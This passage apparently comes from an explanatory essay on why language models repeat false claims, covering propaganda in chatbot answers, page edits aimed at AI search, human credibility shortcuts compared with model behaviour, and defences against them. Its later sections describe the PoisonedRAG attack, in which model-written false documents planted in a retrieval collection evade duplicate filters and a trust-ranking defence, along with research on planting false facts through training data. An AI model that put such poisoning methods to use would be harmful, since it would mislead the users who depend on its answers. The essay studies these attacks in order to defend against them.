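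The title of Alyukov and colleagues' study attributes the references to "information gaps, not manipulation". Both can be involved, because someone can fill a gap on purpose, as Osmanovic Thunström did. Riddle makes the same argument for why the study doesn't contradict NewsGuard's findings. The two sides disagree more about what to do. If gaps are the main problem, publishing reliable pages on neglected subjects should help even when nobody can stop the propaganda. The answers about bixonimania changed after the press coverage, which is consistent with this, but it is a single case and the models may have changed too.

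It is also unclear whether the false claims reached chatbots through training or retrieval. The Alliance for Securing Democracy states that developers' training data includes the network's articles, while Sadeghi and Blachez write about the data that chatbots retrieve. The links in 56 answers are evidence of retrieval in those answers, but the audit gives no evidence for either route in the false answers without links. An effect through training is possible, since laboratory results show that a few thousand documents can plant a false fact in a model. However, those models were trained directly on the documents, while a commercial developer may filter out or merge near-identical articles.

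Asking each question in three ways would help narrow down the source of a false answer. The chatbot would run as usual, then without search, then with search but with the Pravda sites removed from the results. If it still gave the false answer without search, that would suggest the claim came from the model's weights. If the false answer disappeared without search but remained when only the Pravda sites were removed, the chatbot was probably getting the claim from other pages, such as the state media that the network copies. Only a developer could complete the check, by looking for the Pravda articles in the training data.

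### Pages written for AI search

Companies also want chatbots to mention them, and generative engine optimization is the practice of editing web pages so that AI search systems use or cite them more often. The name comes from search engine optimization, which aims to move a page up a list of results. An edited page has to pass two stages, since a search must select it before the model can use it:

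P(answer uses the page) = P(search selects the page) × P(model uses the page | search selects it)

Suppose a search selects a page 10% of the time and the model uses it in half of those cases, so the page affects 5% of answers. If an edit to the page doubles this to 10%, the search may be selecting the page twice as often, or the model may be using it every time it is selected. The first would be a change in ranking and the second a change in how strongly the page influences the model, but someone who sees only the answers can't tell which happened.

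Wan and colleagues' experiment tested only the second stage, where an opening line that tied the page to the question helped more than scholarly wording did. A search engine might respond differently to the same edits. For instance, it could rank a page higher for containing statistics that users often search for, even if those statistics did nothing to persuade the model.

A fair test on live systems would edit a random half of a set of pages and leave the rest alone, because search results change from day to day even when no one edits a page. It would also need to record which pages the search selected. The gains from such edits also depend on competing pages. If every page about the lighthouse added the same opening line, none would stand out. When a subject has only one page, a chatbot might use it even if it is badly written.

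## Do models use the same credibility shortcuts as people?

People also judge claims by how familiar they sound, who makes them and how many others agree. In 1980 the psychologist Shelly Chaiken called this heuristic processing, in which someone applies a simple rule, such as "experts are usually right", without weighing the evidence. In systematic processing, they examine the arguments themselves. A visitor who wants to know when the lighthouse at Orsby Head opened can take the professor's word for it or read the harbour record. Reading the record takes time and some skill, so people tend to do it only when the answer matters to them.

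Decades of psychology research could help predict where language models will go wrong if models respond to these cues for the same reasons people do. If only the behaviour is similar, findings about people may not carry over to models.

### Why familiar claims seem true

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave college students plausible statements about politics, sports and the arts that few of them would have known to be true or false. In three sessions, two weeks apart, the students rated how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. Ratings rose for the statements repeated in every session, whether true or false, and stayed the same for the others.

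A larger experiment gives an idea of the size of this illusory truth effect. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, had 1,000 people in the UK rate 32 statements for truth, interest, sentiment or importance. The participants then rated another 32, half of which they had just seen. If they had first rated a statement for something other than truth, their later truth rating was higher than other people's rating of the same statement when it was new. On a six-point scale, the difference was

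rise = 0.26 − 0.15 × (rating when new − 3.5)

A statement that would score 2 when new therefore gained about 0.49 points, and one that would score 5 gained only 0.04.

The usual explanation is fluency, or how easily a person processes a statement. A second reading takes less effort, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. Griffin and colleagues cite earlier research finding that more repetitions strengthen the effect and a longer gap weakens it.

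The effect disappeared when people had rated a statement's truth the first time they saw it. This is hard to reconcile with Hasher and colleagues' results, because their students rated truth in every session. The time between ratings may explain the difference. Griffin and colleagues' participants typically finished in about ten minutes and could remember their answers, while the students had two weeks to forget theirs.

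Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition raised truth ratings even for claims that contradicted what people knew. For example, someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean might still rate the claim that it is the Atlantic as truer after seeing it repeated. According to *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025), they compared two accounts of these judgements. In one, people search their memory first and rely on fluency, the ease of processing a claim, only if they find nothing. In the other, people can judge by fluency before they search their memory. The second account fitted the data better.

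The order makes a large difference. Suppose someone can recall the right answer 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, saying "true" half the time. They will accept a new false statement 10% of the time. Now suppose that repetition makes the statement feel familiar enough to settle the judgement 20% of the time:

memory first: P(accepts) = 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.12

fluency first: P(accepts) = 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.28

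Repetition adds two percentage points if memory comes first and 18 if fluency does.

Trusting familiar claims is reasonable if true claims circulate more widely than false ones. If people saw 30% of true claims again but only 10% of false ones, seeing a claim again would triple the odds that it was true. In these experiments, the researchers chose which statements to repeat without regard to their truth, so repetition was not evidence of truth and should not have raised the ratings.

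### How long a source's reputation lasts

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) tested the effect of reputation by giving Yale students articles on four disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. Each article was attributed to a trusted source for some students and to a distrusted one for others. The submarine article was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of the students considered trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1.3% considered trustworthy.

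The main analysis covered 61 students, who read four articles each. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a student's opinion moved toward the article, minus the percentage in which it moved away.

| Source | Immediately after reading | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 23.0% | 12.3% |
| Distrusted | 6.6% | 14.0% |

The students learned about the same number of facts from both kinds of source, scoring 84.0% and 81.5% on a quiz, so they hadn't ignored the distrusted articles. Four weeks later, the difference in persuasion had gone. Hovland and Weiss call the delayed gain for distrusted sources a "sleeper effect". They suggest that distrust at first keeps readers from accepting what they have learned, but over time readers stop connecting the content with its source and become more willing to accept it. The students' opinions of the sources had not changed significantly.

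The effect varied a good deal by topic. Oppenheimer's name produced a net change of 36.0%, compared with none for *Pravda*, but on the future of cinemas a distrusted gossip columnist produced slightly more change than *Fortune* magazine (16.7% versus 12.9%). The experiment had no neutral source, so it can't show whether trusted names made the message more persuasive or distrusted names made it less so.

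Relying on reputation makes sense when a source has a good record on the subject and the reader can't check the claim. A nuclear physicist's view of an atomic submarine deserves more weight than a columnist's. The shortcut fails when readers remember the claim but forget who made it, since the claim is no better supported after four weeks than it was on the first day.

### Four articles, one expert

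*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) tested whether people consider where agreeing sources got their information. Three groups, totaling 240 people, read invented news articles about Japan's economy. Two groups read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. The optimistic articles cited four different experts in one group and the same expert in the other. The third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

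The researchers ran two further versions. One used student essays about a Swedish tax, so that readers couldn't assume professional journalists had vetted the expert. The other used the news articles again but asked people to identify the sources before giving their rating. The table shows how much higher the ratings were than those of people who read one article on each side.

| Version | Four articles, four sources | Four articles, one source |
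|---|---|---|
| News articles | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays | +12 | +11 |
| News articles, sources identified first | +14 | +11 |

If people had properly discounted the shared source, the last column would show no increase. Most had noticed that the source was the same, and in the first version the result held even among those who identified every source correctly.

None of the three differences between the two columns was statistically significant. They average about two points, with a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points. People may ignore independence completely or apply a small discount, but one far below the 14 points or so that a full discount would require.

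In another version, people first said that independent agreement was more believable than agreement from one source, but then failed to apply this to the articles. They did discount repeated reports when the claim was about something a person could witness. People apparently understand the principle but don't always see that it applies to news and expert opinion.

*How Convincing Is a Crowd?* tested 78 people in the US on 60 real claims, using imitation social-media posts. Almost everyone moved toward the consensus. Most people took the shortcut of giving independent agreement no extra weight, but some didn't.

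### Testing models for the illusory truth effect

Griffin and colleagues ran their repetition experiment with 1,000 simulated participants on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that was among the leading models at the time. The model keeps no memory between prompts, so the researchers listed its earlier ratings in the second prompt. For example, they might tell the model that it had rated "Most frogs are green" as quite uninteresting, then ask whether the statement was true.

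For statements in the middle of the scale, earlier exposure raised the model's truth ratings by 0.54 points, about twice the rise in people. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.95. As in people, the rise was smaller for statements that already scored highly, and it disappeared when the statements had also been rated for truth the first time. Ratings of interest, sentiment and importance did not rise in the model or in people.

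These other ratings matter because familiarity can make people like or value things more, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Suppose repetition raised a model's ratings for the truth, importance and interest of the lighthouse's 1862 date from 4 to 5. The model might just give higher numbers to anything it has read before. A rise in the truth rating alone would be better evidence that repetition affects how the model judges truth.

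The model still disagreed with people about many individual statements. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" the top truth score of 6.0, while people gave it 2.0.

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four newer models with the same 100 statements. Each model played a social-media user and read five feeds of four posts, commenting on, resharing or ignoring each post. One statement appeared in every feed, and the others only once. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The researchers varied the statements and feeds and collected 336,000 ratings. The table shows the estimated difference in ratings between repeated and new statements.

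| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose the most. They attribute Qwen's higher ratings to mere exposure, because its importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano's differences in truth and importance ratings were not statistically significant.

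The difference between Gemma and Qwen is less clear than these labels suggest. Gemma's ratings rose on all four scales, whereas Griffin and colleagues' human participants showed a rise only for truth. Subtracting the average change on the other three scales from the change in truth ratings leaves 0.51 points for Gemma, 0.31 for Qwen and 0.29 for Llama. By that measure, the truth-specific effect is about as large in Qwen as in Llama. But a point on the truth scale may not be equivalent to a point on the importance scale, so this calculation can't show conclusively how the models differ either.

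The experiment compares five exposures with none, so it can't show whether the second to fifth exposures added anything to the first. The model's own comments and reshares also stayed in the context, so if it had reshared a claim several times, its later rating may reflect those reshares as well as the repetition.

A model's ratings also depended heavily on what else was in the feed. Differences between feeds accounted for 25.3% of the variation in ratings, and differences between statements for 24.3%. Repetition, the type of rating and the model together accounted for 6.4%. All four models were small, and larger ones may behave differently. Bouleimen and colleagues mention a study by Geng and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion, but discussion adds new arguments, so that result isn't evidence of a repetition effect.

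### Similar behaviour, different causes

When Hasher and colleagues repeated a statement to students after two weeks, the students had only their memories to rely on. The models in these experiments still had the earlier text in their context when they gave their ratings. Griffin and colleagues considered using two separate prompts but rejected the idea because nothing would have carried over from one to the other.

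Repetition in training resembles human memory more closely, because its effects remain in the weights after the text is gone. But the causes differ. People find a repeated statement easier to process and mistake that ease for a sign of truth, whereas next-token training directly rewards a model for giving repeated text a higher probability. A model can therefore learn to state a common claim without anything like a judgement about whether it is true.

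Copying from the context can also look like the illusory truth effect. The smallest Pythia model tested by Fouilhé and colleagues, for example, chose London as Poland's capital even when the context stated that it was not. Copying explains truth ratings less well, because the repeated text doesn't contain the rating. A claim about a lighthouse doesn't include the 6 that a model might give it. Experiments that collect ratings are therefore better evidence of a human-like effect than experiments that count how often a model repeats a claim.

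Copying could still explain one of Griffin and colleagues' results. Neither people nor the model rated repeated statements as truer when their first rating had been for truth. In people, thinking about accuracy at the start seems to prevent the effect. The model's result may have a different cause, because its second prompt included its earlier truth rating and it could have copied that number.

Models may also have learned the shortcut from human writing. People tend to treat familiar claims as true, and if their writing reflects this, a model trained to predict it could reproduce the habit without any equivalent of fluency. Griffin and colleagues call this a "parrot" explanation. They also suggest that the model may detect from its own internal activity that a statement has appeared before, which would be closer to fluency. Familiarity may also be part of how people use the word "true",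 and the model may have learned this usage. Or the model may have picked up a pattern that isn't in its training text at all. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. One could test them by changing the relevant patterns in the training text and checking whether the effect changes too, as Griffin and colleagues suggest for a separate effect involving political news.

Studies of models' internal activity have not yet settled the question. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined other biases, such as a preference for whichever option comes first. In versions of Llama and Qwen, it found directions in the models' internal activity that separated prompts encouraging a bias from prompts discouraging it. Adjusting the activity along these directions reduced biased answers by 26–32%. The two models' directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity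 of 0.01 (1 would mean identical), but the adjustments worked at similar rates in both. Huang and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the models are organised in similar ways.

The low similarity is weak evidence that the models use different mechanisms. Models trained separately have no common system of internal coordinates, so their directions would probably look unrelated even if both models worked the same way. Similar success rates are also weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because different mechanisms can respond equally well to an adjustment. It will be even harder to tell whether a model and a person share a mechanism.

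The sleeper effect may have a parallel in training, since Slocum and colleagues' models learned plausible false claims despite notices that the documents were false. But Hovland and Weiss's students at first resisted articles from sources they distrusted, while the notices made little difference to the models from the start. When a source is named in the context, forgetting it can't play the same role, because the model can read the name every time it answers.

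### How far the analogy holds

Griffin and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence for the analogy because the model matched people in several respects. Its truth ratings rose but its other ratings didn't, and statements that already seemed true gained less. A general tendency to give higher numbers to familiar text would not have produced this combination.

In the second experiment, on political news, the model also matched people on an effect that the original researchers had not predicted. In a published study of 7,286 people in 15 countries, blaming immigrants for an economic problem made an article *less* persuasive. The same wording made it less persuasive to text-davinci-003, but the effect was nearly eight times as large, at 0.93 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.12 in people. Of the 12 effects tested, three were significant in both people and the model, four were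 significant in neither, and five were significant in only one.

Two of those five show that a model can match people on average and still respond for different reasons. People who felt unfairly deprived were more willing to act after reading an article that blamed politicians or immigrants. The level of deprivation given in the prompt affected the model's responses, but it did not change the effect of the blame. Griffin and colleagues suggest this may be because they simplified the participants, assigning levels of deprivation without regard to age, education or politics.

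Models and people also have similar preferences among sources. The students trusted a medical journal over a popular magazine, and Schuster and colleagues' models preferred institutions to individuals. Medical rank strongly affected the small models that Mammen and colleagues tested. In both people and models, judgements can depart from stated principles. Yousif and colleagues' participants said that independent agreement was worth more but gave it no clear extra weight, and some of Schuster and colleagues' models chose answers that contradicted their stated preferences between sources.

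Differences between models are evidence against the analogy with people. Bouleimen and colleagues tested four models and found a different pattern in each. Models learn from much of the same human writing, so a shortcut that came directly from this writing should appear more consistently across them. Differences in later training could explain some of the variation, but then the human habit would be a poor guide to how any particular model behaves.

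People and models may also respond to copied claims for different reasons. In Yousif and colleagues' study, people read four separate articles that relied on one expert, and they may have given each writer some credit for agreeing. Schuster and colleagues' models responded mainly to the repetition of a table. A direct comparison would give people the duplicated tables and models the four articles.

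Social cues also weaken the analogy between models and people. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, a person's age, gender and academic title only weakly affected which answer the models chose. The effects should have been stronger if models had simply absorbed the ways people judge one another. They may have been weak partly because developers train models to avoid relying on age and gender. It was also sensible to give these details little weight, because they had little to do with the questions. Still, the models were not applying a general rule that higher status means greater credibility.

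Chaiken's distinction is difficult to apply to models. People can switch to systematic processing when a question matters to them, but many of the experiments gave models no chance to reason before answering. Such reasoning might be an equivalent, but longer reasoning rarely made models abandon the claims that Slocum and colleagues had planted. Tang and Lin found that short arguments swayed models more than expert labels did. The models may have been responding to the content of the arguments, or to the additional text in favour of one answer.

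Researchers could test fluency without repetition. If fluency explains why repeated statements seem truer to people, an unfamiliar statement should also seem truer when its wording is easier to process. Researchers could write pairs of statements that make the same claim, one in wording that is much more predictable to a model, and ask both people and models to rate each statement's truth, importance and interest. If both groups rated the more predictable version as truer, but not as more important or interesting, that would be better evidence of a shared mechanism than any of the repetition experiments.

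## What reduces these effects, and what does it cost?

Developers can try to weaken the influence of repetition, professional titles and false pages. They can change the training data, the model, the pages a search passes to the model, or the way a system turns those pages into an answer. But repetition and titles are often useful signals, so a model that responds less to them may also reject a true correction or ignore a physician who is right.

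### Removing copies from the training data

Deleting repeated text is the most direct way to reduce repetition bias. The simplest method computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so this method misses reworded copies.

Suppose 100 pages date the lighthouse at Orsby Head. Of the 60 that give the wrong year, 1862, 40 copy the guidebook's text exactly and 20 paraphrase it. The 40 that give 1874 come from people who checked the date separately. Removing exact duplicates leaves 21 pages for 1862 and 40 for 1874, which lowers the share with the wrong year from 60% to 34%. But if someone had used a language model to reword all 60 pages, this method would remove none of them.

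Duplicate filters have failed against PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants false documents in the collection a RAG system searches. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the filter removed none of the false documents because a language model had written each one separately, so the attack succeeded as often as it did without the filter. A filter that looks for exact copies in training data would miss such documents for the same reason. These paraphrases could still change a model's direct answers, as paraphrases did in Slocum and colleagues' experiments.

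A stricter filter could group pages by meaning. In the lighthouse example, it would keep only one page for each claimed year, so 40 separate checks of the year would count no more than the guidebook. The filter would also delete copies of true statements. Models recall a fact better when more documents state it, so a model might never learn rare facts that appear mostly in copies.

Deduplication does not help against a false claim that recurs consistently in texts that are not copies of each other. In Krestnikov's experiments, models lost their preference for correct solutions when the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, even though each wrong solution appeared only once.

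Filtering by source can also fail. Keeping only peer-reviewed work would have let in the *Cureus* paper that described bixonimania as real, and removing unpopular claims would have removed the harbour record if the guidebook's date had spread widely enough.

Source labels keep the text and let the model learn which kinds of source to rely on, but there is little evidence that they work. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags had only a small effect in a small model learning invented aliases, and Slocum and colleagues' notices hardly weakened the plausible claims. A label probably helps only if the model has already learned what it predicts, and even then it can reinforce errors that established sources share.

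### Training a model to ignore a second copy

Changing the instructions takes much less work than changing the data. Schuster and colleagues told models to identify the sources behind each option, assess their credibility and disregard simple repetition. This moved the models back toward their original preferences, but in most cases it didn't fully restore the original ranking of sources. It reduced the effect of one user's repeated table more than the effect of two users agreeing, as it should.

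They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in their study, using a method called knowledge distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". Here the teacher was the original model, with its weights fixed, and the student was the same model with a small set of extra trainable weights. The teacher read two conflicting tables once each. The student read the same two tables, and also a version in which one of them appeared twice. Training reduced the loss

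L = λ D(T_once ‖ S_once) + (1 − λ) D(T_once ‖ S_repeated), with λ = 0.2

T and S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the two answers. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they separate:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The term weighted by λ keeps the student close to the original model when nothing is repeated. The other term, which has four times the weight, penalises the student for answering differently when a table appears twice.

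Suppose the teacher gives 1862 a probability of 0.40 after reading the tables from the guidebook and the harbour record once each. The student gives the same probability, but raises it to 0.75 when the guidebook's table appears twice. The divergence is zero without repetition and about 0.27 with it, so the loss is 0.8 × 0.27 ≈ 0.22. Training reduces the loss by moving the student's 0.75 toward 0.40.

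The training set contained 1,500 conflicts about 12 fictional entities, with newspapers and individuals as sources. The test used the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social-media users as sources, so the student couldn't succeed by memorising particular sources. The table shows averages over seven training runs, in percentage points.

| Conflict | Preference for government, before | Preference for government, after | Effect of repeating the other table, before | Effect of repeating the other table, after |
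|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 29.6 | 21.5 | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Government against social media | 3.4 | 9.1 | 33.2 | 7.2 |

After training, repetition had a weaker effect than either preference, though only slightly weaker in the conflict with social media. The "after" figures also reflect a prompt to consider the sources' credibility, so fine-tuning alone may have achieved less.

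The model lost about a quarter of its preference for a government table over one with no source. Its preference for government over social media nearly tripled, although the training was meant to preserve the original preferences. The prompt about credibility may have caused the increase. In a dispute where the social-media users were right, the stronger preference would be a harmful bias toward institutions.

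After training, the model also treated identical tables from two users more like a single table with two names above it. That is sensible if one user copied the other, but it gives too little weight to agreement between two people who each checked the date. Schuster and colleagues point out that deleting duplicates would have worked just as well in their simple setup. In a real system, copies are harder to find, and deleting them regardless of source would hide a second source's agreement. The researchers don't know whether their method would work outside their tables of invented facts.

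### Subtracting expertise

Researchers can also weaken a cue without retraining the model, by changing its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Expert*, applied this to expert endorsements. For 100 questions in science, medicine and law, they generated answers in the styles of people at four levels of expertise. All the answers were correct, so the versions were meant to differ only in how expert they sounded. The researchers then calculated

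expertise direction = average activation for the most expert style − average activation for the least expert style

They subtracted this direction from each model's activations while it answered multiple-choice questions. When an expert endorsed a wrong answer, the subtraction improved accuracy in every model they tried, though by varying amounts. It worked best in the middle layers and had little effect on accuracy when nobody endorsed an answer. Adding the direction instead made endorsements from low-ranking people more persuasive.

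These tests used wrong endorsements, but a model that ignores experts also loses the benefit of right ones. The original endorsement results give an idea of how much is at stake. On the medical exam questions in MedQA, a physician's endorsement raised the accuracy of Phi-4-Reasoning by 28.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 37.9 points when it was wrong. If physicians are right a fraction r of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the questions,

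average change = 28.6r − 37.9(1 − r)

The endorsement helps on average if the physician is right more than about 57% of the time. A physician who was right 90% of the time would raise accuracy by about 22 points, and completely removing the model's deference would lose that gain. Subtraction makes most sense where endorsements are unreliable or easy to fake. Mammen and colleagues tested only open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

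### Reading each page separately

A model that reads all the retrieved passages at once can be swayed by their order, their length and how often they repeat a claim. Isolate-then-aggregate methods get an answer from each passage separately and then combine them. According to Mohanty and colleagues, one such method, RobustRAG, can guarantee its answer as long as the number of corrupted passages stays below a calculated limit.

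A majority vote shows how such a guarantee can work. Suppose ten pages, read separately, produce seven answers of 1874, two of 1862 and one of 1880, so 1874 leads by five votes. Changing one page from 1874 to 1862 reduces the lead by two, so an attacker must change at least three pages to alter the result. The guarantee covers up to two changed pages, but it doesn't cover errors that pages copied from a shared source. If seven of the ten had copied the guidebook, the vote would return 1862, and the guarantee would protect that wrong answer.

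Isolation can also lose an answer that requires combining pages. For example, one page might report that the lighthouse opened in the same year as the harbour, and another might give the year the harbour opened.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced MADAM-RAG, which adds discussion to this design. A separate agent answers from each document alone, and all the agents run on the same language model. An aggregator summarises the answers and gives an explanation, and the agents can then revise their answers. The process stops after three rounds, or earlier if no agent changes its answer. Documents can disagree even when all of them are correct. If a question asks for Michael Jordan's year of birth, documents about the basketball player and the professor of the same name should produce two answers.

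The researchers tested the system on FaithEval, where some documents contain false information, and on RAMDocs, a dataset they built. RAMDocs has 500 ambiguous questions. On average, each has 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents, 1.7 of which are false or irrelevant. A reply counted as correct only if it included every valid answer and no false ones.

| Model | FaithEval, all documents in one prompt | FaithEval, MADAM-RAG | RAMDocs, all documents in one prompt | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG |
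|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% | 43.1% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% | 57.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 38.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

On FaithEval, GPT-4o-mini scored 31.0% with no documents. Putting all the documents in one prompt lowered that score, while MADAM-RAG raised it. The gains on RAMDocs were much smaller, between 1.8 and 5.8 points.

Wang and colleagues also tested Llama on 200 questions that each had two correct answers, one supported by a single document and the other by one to three. As the support became more unequal, the single-prompt method's score fell by up to 8%, mainly because it left out the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG was affected less because each document had its own agent.

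False documents lowered performance more. When the researchers gave each of two correct answers one document and added up to three documents for a false answer, performance fell by 46% in both the single-prompt method and Astute RAG, which groups retrieved documents by consistency and compares them with the model's own knowledge. MADAM-RAG's score also fell, but it stayed above the others regardless of how many false documents were added. Reading pages separately can't solve copying, because three copies of a false page result in three agents supporting the false answer, and the aggregator can't detect that the pages share an origin.

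The discussion also takes much more computation. With 5.5 documents and three rounds, a question needs about 17 calls to the agents and three to the aggregator, compared with one call for an ordinary prompt. The aggregator made answers more precise but left out slightly more correct answers, so it may still drop a true claim that has little support. These models are larger than those in the fine-tuning experiment, but none is recent.

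### When several models read the same false pages

Asking different models the same question is a weaker check if they all read the same pages. Mohanty and colleagues built a defence called TriShieldRAG that screens documents as they enter the collection, ranks retrieved documents by trust, and puts the question to Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2. They tested it against the PoisonedRAG attack by adding five false documents for each of 100 questions to a collection of 2.7 million passages from the Natural Questions dataset.

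The defence reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. Almost all of this reduction came from the entry screen, which worked because every false document began with the exact question it targeted. When the researchers removed the question and gave each document an ordinary title, the screen missed all 500. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it. On another dataset, HotpotQA, the rates were 85% and 86%.

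The trust ranking failed because it treated shared wording as a sign of trustworthiness. False documents written to support one claim resemble each other more than separately written true ones do. On Natural Questions, the false documents ranked as more trustworthy than the true ones once they made up about 21% of the retrieved set, while the researchers had expected this to happen at 50%. The threshold was 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on a third dataset.

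Mohanty and colleagues chose how many of the five retrieved documents were false to examine the later stages directly. Agreement among the three models has a maximum of 1, which means they all give the same answer.

| False documents out of five | Attack succeeds | Average agreement among the models | Questions on which the system discarded a true document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 of 100 |
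| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 of 100 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 of 100 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 of 100 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 of 100 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 of 100 |

When all five documents were false, the models' agreement was 0.96 and the system gave the attacker's answer on 99% of questions. Agreement was almost as high when none were false. It mostly reflects whether the documents agree with one another, so it is weak evidence that the answer is true. The three models' errors weren't independent, even though the models came from different companies. On several questions, Claude gave the right answer or pointed out the contradiction, but the two smaller models outvoted it.

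When the models disagreed, the system dropped the least trusted document and asked again. The researchers think this often removed true evidence during an attack, but the table only partly supports this explanation, because the system discarded true documents mainly when there were few or no false ones. The models sometimes phrased the same fact differently, and the system treated this as a conflict. Even when nobody is attacking, the defence therefore loses evidence, and it needs three to six model calls per question instead of one.

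### Giving reliable claims more weight

Counting pages or models doesn't measure how good the evidence is. A system could instead score each claim for credibility, as Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) do in *ReliableRAG*. Their system breaks documents into short statements consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "lighthouse, opened in, 1874". One language model rates how credible each statement is, and the system calculates

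reliability = α × relevance to the question + (1 − α) × credibility

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and α is 0.5. A false statement with a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.3 gets a combined score of 0.6, while a true one with scores of 0.7 and 0.9 gets 0.8. The system selects the highest-scoring statements, links them into chains of reasoning and passes the chains to the model that writes the answer.

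Jiang and colleagues tested the method on questions that require facts from several documents, and added one document of false information to each question. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from Llama 3 8B. The two middle columns use model-generated credibility scores, and the last column shows the paper's "ideal" setting.

| Test | Ordinary RAG, no false document | Ordinary RAG, one false document | Excluding documents with low scores | ReliableRAG | ReliableRAG, ideal setting |
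|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 49.9% | 19.3% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 53.4% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 23.5% | 12.5% | 23.4% | 29.9% | 45.4% |
| MuSiQue | 18.9% | 3.3% | 15.3% | 19.5% | 29.1% |

A single false document more than halved accuracy on HotpotQA, and ReliableRAG recovered about two-thirds of the loss. Excluding documents with low scores did almost as well on that test, but ReliableRAG had a clearer lead on the other two. Accuracy was 10 to 16 points lower with generated scores than in the ideal setting, so the quality of the scores matters at least as much as the reasoning that follows.

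A model that rates credibility from its own knowledge can also reject a true correction. If it learned in training that the lighthouse opened in 1862, it may give the harbour record's date a low score. The correction would then never reach the model that writes the answer, and retrieval would fail when it is most useful. Scoring every statement also takes many more model calls, although a system can make them before anyone asks a question. The models that wrote the answers had only 7 to 8 billion parameters.

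### Which sources should a model prefer?

Many of these remedies depend on judging which sources deserve more weight. Schuster and colleagues' training method avoids this by copying the original model's preferences, whatever they are. They argue that no ranking of sources is right in every context. In their view, trusting institutions is generally good, but lobbyists or interest groups can capture an institution, and people from marginalised groups may be more credible about their own circumstances than official sources.

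A better aim than a fixed ranking is to weight each source by how often it is right about the subject in question. Suppose again that a government agency is right 80% of the time and social-media users 60%. If n users contradict the agency, with independent errors and two possible answers,

odds for the users' answer = (0.6/0.4)ⁿ / (0.8/0.2) = 1.5ⁿ / 4

With three users, the odds that their answer is right are 0.84, a probability of 46%, so the agency's answer is still the better choice. With four, the odds are 1.27, or 56%, and a model that always put government first would choose the less likely answer. Four copies of one post would count as a single user. If the agency has a reason to mislead on a subject and is right only half the time, even one user should outweigh it.

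Setting such weights requires knowing how accurate each source has been on each subject. This is hard to work out for disputed questions, which have no agreed answers to check against, and a new source has no history to judge. A system that gave little weight to unknown sources would resist invented experts and fake news sites, but it would also be slow to accept a correction from an unknown person who had just found the harbour record.
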